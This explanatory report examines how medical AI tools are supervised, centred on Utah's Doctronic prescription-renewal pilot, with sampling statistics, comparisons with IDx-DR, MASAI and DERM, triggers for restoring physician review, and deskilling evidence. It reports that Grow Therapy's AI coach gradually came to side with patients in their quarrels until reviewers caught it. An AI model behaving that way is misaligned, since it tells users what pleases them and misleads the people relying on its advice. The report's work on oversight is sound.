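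The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that the pilot was already operating safely because a physician was reviewing every renewal. They added that several medical professionals had vetted it before launch, and that the state could change or cancel it if it missed its safety benchmarks. This is a reasonable defence of phase one, but the board was worried about renewals without a physician. The state's main argument, that a physician reviews every renewal, will no longer be true when phase two starts.

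In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) argued that agreement rates alone don't establish that a tool is safe to work independently. It asked for independent evidence on whether the tool misses important problems or does worse for some groups of patients. The state has since started an independent evaluation, which the original plan didn't include.

The state's best argument concerns the care Doctronic's patients would otherwise receive. In its May memorandum, the state points out that ordinary renewals often get little attention, because a covering clinician may work through a queue without looking closely at recent tests. Most states, including Utah, also let pharmacists supply emergency refills without the prescriber's authorization, and patients who can't get an appointment may stop taking their medicine. These points suggest comparing Doctronic with the alternatives, but that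 comparison also requires an error rate for ordinary renewals.

The memorandum also describes the comparison as imperfect. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine her. Doctronic renews medicines for chronic illness, where past tests and notes are most useful, but a database of dispensed prescriptions doesn't contain them. The memorandum recommends encouraging patients to share their medical record or accept a free video visit, without requiring either.

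The document leaves this optional partly on the grounds that the list of medicines already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet it calls for laboratory results before the software renews chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug, or any of three drugs that reduce clotting. So the list evidently included some medicines for which the record matters.

Its other proposals match supervision to the drug. They would remove flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, from the list. Before renewing one of the three clotting drugs, the software would have to ask about signs of bleeding, new painkillers and planned procedures, and refer any "yes" to a physician. The patient would also have to see a physician after about 90 days. According to its slides, the state removed one drug, and HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026)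 later reported that two had been removed.

Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, had raised some of these problems in March. In a commentary summarised in Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), she noted the limited evidence from before the launch and the company's attempt to disclaim liability. She added that physicians use expiring prescriptions to get patients in for check-ups, so an accurate renewal service could still lead to worse care.

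Her broader worry, described in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, is "scope creep", where approving one use of AI can quickly lead to a much larger role than anyone first intended. Utah's program as a whole is growing in this way. The state has allowed another company to renew some psychiatric medicines, approved three more health pilots in October, and asked the medical board to help assess about 40 new proposals. Doctronic's list has become shorter so far, although the company hopes to add injectable drugs. To guard against scope creep, a hospital can start every new drug or task at phase one, even if the same software already runs with less supervision elsewhere. The AMA's framework supports this approach because it ties an AI's authority to evidence about a particular function.

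### What a monthly sample would catch

In phase three, physicians would see only a small share of renewals. Suppose the software handles 1,000 cases a month, each with a 0.5% chance of a serious error, and a physician reviews a random 100. Even if she never misses an error, the chance that she sees at least one is

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

With a 10% sample, the physician would find no errors in about six months out of ten, while an average of five patients a month received a seriously wrong renewal. She would need six months of sampling for a 95% chance of finding at least one error, and by then there would have been about 30. With a 5% sample, which the agreement also allows, her chance of finding an error in a given month falls to 22%. If she catches only 60% of the errors in a 10% sample, the chance is 26%.

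A hospital is much more likely to find errors if it concentrates reviews on the riskier cases. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 renewals are for riskier drugs or patients with several illnesses, and these account for four of the five expected errors. If the physician spends 80 of her 100 reviews on this group and picks the other 20 at random from the rest, her chance of seeing at least one error rises from 39% to 81%. She still needs those 20 because the hospital may be wrong about where the errors are.

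Other people will sometimes notice what the sample misses. Doctronic has to label its renewals so that pharmacists know an AI produced them, and a pharmacist or patient can ask for a physician. After about three months, the state reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither the company nor the public had told it of any serious safety incident. This is reassuring but weak evidence, because although the company must report harm it learns of, a patient whose kidneys slowly get worse may never connect this with a renewal. Somebody should contact a sample of patients a few months after their renewals and ask what happened.

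### Three tools that needed less human reading

Some tools already do part of the reading that specialists used to do. Developers and hospitals had different kinds of evidence for three of them.

| | IDx-DR | Software in the MASAI trial | DERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Finds eye damage from diabetes | Scores mammograms for cancer risk | Sorts suspicious skin lesions |
| Reading that people gave up | An eye specialist's reading of the photographs | The second reading of most lower-risk mammograms | At some NHS hospitals, a dermatologist's check of lesions the software classes as benign |
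| Main evidence | A trial with 900 patients, judged against expert graders | A randomised trial with more than 105,000 women | Clinical studies and results from NHS use |
| What people still do | Take the photographs and treat patients | Read every mammogram at least once | Take the photographs and assess everyone the software doesn't clear |

In its main trial, the autonomous retinal screener IDx-DR detected 87.2% of patients with disease (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 90.7% of healthy patients (its specificity). The researchers had set minimums of 85% and 82.5% in advance. They compared the software's results with those of expert graders who had more detailed images, so the trial result didn't depend on whether a clinic's own doctor agreed with the software.

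If 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, a screener with these figures finds 87, misses 13 and refers 84 healthy people. Those 13 patients would be a serious problem if the disease progressed in days. It usually takes years, so yearly screening gives the software another chance. (The second chance is worth less if the software misses the same patient for the same reason.)

The Swedish MASAI trial had already shown that radiologists using the software could do 44% less reading and still find more cancers. Some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm, so to learn whether radiologists missed fewer dangerous ones, the researchers waited to count interval cancers, which appear between a clear mammogram and the next screening. Their 2026 results in *The Lancet* showed 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 with ordinary double reading. The difference could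 be due to chance, but the trial ruled out an increase of more than 20%, the limit the researchers had set. Sensitivity was 80.5% with the software and 73.8% without it, and specificity was the same.

MASAI provides the strongest evidence of the three because women were assigned at random and the outcome didn't depend on a reviewer's opinion. It supports replacing two readers with one for most women.

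NHS staff photograph a skin lesion through a magnifying lens, and DERM, software made by the British company Skin Analytics, determines whether it needs a specialist. Hospitals at first had a dermatologist check the lesions DERM classified as benign, which used up much of the time the software was meant to save. Some later dropped this check, leaving that part of DERM's work unsupervised. In 2025 NICE, the body that advises the NHS on treatments and technology, recommended DERM for three years of use while hospitals collect more evidence, including on how well it works on black and brown skin.

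Dropping the second reading removes the easiest way to find a missed cancer. The hospital then has to match the patients it discharged against later cancer records, or have a dermatologist check a random sample. It should also be wary of the share of cleared lesions that turn out to be harmless. If 3% of referred lesions are melanomas, a program that cleared every lesion would miss every melanoma, yet 97% of the lesions it cleared would be harmless. Sensitivity, the share of cancers the software caught, is the better measure.

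Doctronic's evidence is weaker than any of these, since its published results mainly show agreement with its own physicians. A trial on the scale of MASAI would be excessive for renewing an antihistamine, but 250 patients and an agreement rate are too little to justify removing the physician when the drug is a blood thinner.

### When to bring supervision back

Schedule B describes how the Utah pilot advances through its phases but gives no rule for returning to an earlier one. The state can step in at any time, but a hospital should agree beforehand on the conditions for restoring supervision rather than argue about them during a crisis.

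| What has changed | How the hospital finds out | What it brings back |
|---|---|---|
| Performance has drifted | More errors in the monthly sample, or an unexplained change in the tool's decisions | Approval before use for the affected cases |
| The supplier has updated the software | A notice from the supplier, or a new version number in the log | A replay of old cases, then approval of the first new ones |
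| The tool has new patients or tasks | Ages, diagnoses or drugs outside the range it was tested on | The first phase, for that group only |
| Someone may have come to serious harm | A report from a patient, pharmacist or doctor | Approval of all similar cases from the same day, and a search for earlier ones |

Drift is a change in a tool's performance over time caused by changes in patients, data, medical practice or software. For example, a new guideline might advise against a drug in older patients while the software keeps renewing it under the old rule.

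To spot drift, a hospital needs to know how much a figure varies by chance. If a tool normally recommends renewal for 72% of 1,000 requests a month, chance alone will usually keep the figure between 69% and 75%. A jump to 80% means something has changed. The cause might be harmless, such as a batch of simple requests from a new clinic, but somebody should identify it before those renewals go on unchecked.

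The same reasoning gives a rule for minor errors in the monthly sample. Suppose the hospital accepts an error rate of 1% and restores approval when it finds four or more errors among 100 cases. If the rate stayed at 1%, chance alone would lead the hospital to restore approval in about 2% of months, or once every four or five years. If the rate rose to 5%, the hospital would restore approval in 74% of months. After a single serious error, the hospital should restore approval for that drug while it investigates.

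After an update, the hospital can save work by running the new version on cases physicians have already reviewed. If it gives a different answer in 30 of 1,000 cases, they need to review only those 30 again. This test is incomplete when the software interviews patients, because the new version may ask different questions, and patients' earlier answers can't show what it would have missed. The physicians should therefore also approve a batch of new cases in advance.

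Restoring supervision takes staff time. Approving 1,000 renewals a month at three minutes each takes 50 hours, which the hospital won't have if it has given the reviewers other jobs. It needs to keep people in reserve or be ready to suspend the tool and send patients back to their usual doctors. Either way, it should restore supervision before looking for the cause, because a delay could leave more patients with the wrong treatment, while a false alarm wastes some hours of work.

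### Using reviews to improve the tool

Reviewers' findings can help a tool's makers correct it, as well as help determine whether it is ready for less supervision. Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*, describe how this worked at Grow Therapy, an American company whose AI coach talks to patients between therapy sessions. The coach held about 350,000 conversations in ten months, far too many for clinicians to read.

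The company instructs the coach not to diagnose, prescribe or act as a therapist. A second AI model checks each message for signs of danger, such as suicidal thoughts. If the risk seems serious, the software pauses the conversation, shows crisis contacts and alerts the patient's therapist, who decides whether to restore access. The therapist can also switch the coach off for any patient. These controls can restore supervision for one patient without stopping the service for others.

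Another model scores every conversation for quality, and clinicians use the scores to choose which ones to read. They prioritize safety alerts, read more of the low-scoring and unusually long conversations, and add a random sample of the rest. Clinicians confirmed low quality about four times as often in the flagged conversations as in the others.

Scult and colleagues give two examples of reviewers' findings that led to changes in the system. In the first, the software was sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis services unnecessarily. The company adjusted the safety threshold, and there were fewer unnecessary interruptions. In the second, the coach's responses favored the patient's side in quarrels with other people. The company traced this to how much of the earlier conversation the coach was given, which gradually shifted its responses toward the patient's view. When the company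 gave it less of the history, it agreed with patients less often.

The second problem would have been hard to find by approving replies one at a time, since each might seem kind and reasonable. The reviewers had to read whole conversations and notice the same pattern in many of them.

The report is a company's account of its own product, and several of the researchers work for Grow Therapy or advise it. They write that the new threshold did not weaken the detection of real danger, but they give no figures for missed cases. An outsider would most want to see those figures, because a change that reduces false alarms can easily cause more misses.

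Doctronic faces the same choice. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians found many escalations overly cautious. Suppose tuning removed half of the 87 unnecessary escalations per 1,000 requests, but also a tenth of the 193 justified ones. The AI would then recommend about 84 renewals that a physician would question, instead of 65. Fewer patients would wait unnecessarily, but physicians would not have tested this version of the tool in phase one. The count towards the next phase should restart for the cases that the change affects.

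### Whether the supervisors keep their skill

Restoring supervision works only if clinicians are still good at the task after months or years of leaving it to software. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* raised doubts about this. They studied colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, at four Polish centres that had started using AI to point out possible growths. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

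The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. One explanation is that the doctors had come to rely on the software to point out growths and searched less carefully without it.

Critics pointed out that the study was observational, so something else could have changed at the same time. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, and busier doctors may have found less because they were tired or rushed. The patients may also have differed. In the later period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the original 28.4%. This gives the critics some support, because loss of skill in unaided examinations can't easily explain why examinations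 with AI did no better than the old ones.

The study therefore gives reason for concern but doesn't prove that using AI made the doctors less skilled, and three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. A better study would assign doctors at random to work with or without AI for a year and then test all of them without it. It should also distinguish doctors who have lost the skill from those who still have it but no longer make the effort, because the second group's performance may recover as soon as they know the software is off.

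A hospital can measure its own staff without waiting for that study by repeating its planted-error test every few months and comparing the results with those from before supervision was reduced. A decline in detection can determine whether supervision helps. The reviewer who caught 60% of errors and spoiled 2% of correct outputs improved the results of any tool that was wrong more than 3.2% of the time. If she caught only 40% of errors and still spoiled 2% of correct outputs, she would help only with tools that were wrong more than 4.8% of the time. Bringing her back to supervise a tool with a 4% error rate would then make its results slightly worse.

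Regular practice without the tool is the obvious precaution. Doctors could do one colonoscopy list in ten with the software off, and a pharmacist could decide some renewals before seeing the AI's recommendation. If patients might be worse off without the tool, staff can practise on old cases with known outcomes. New doctors need this practice most, because those who have always had the software may never have learned to work without it.
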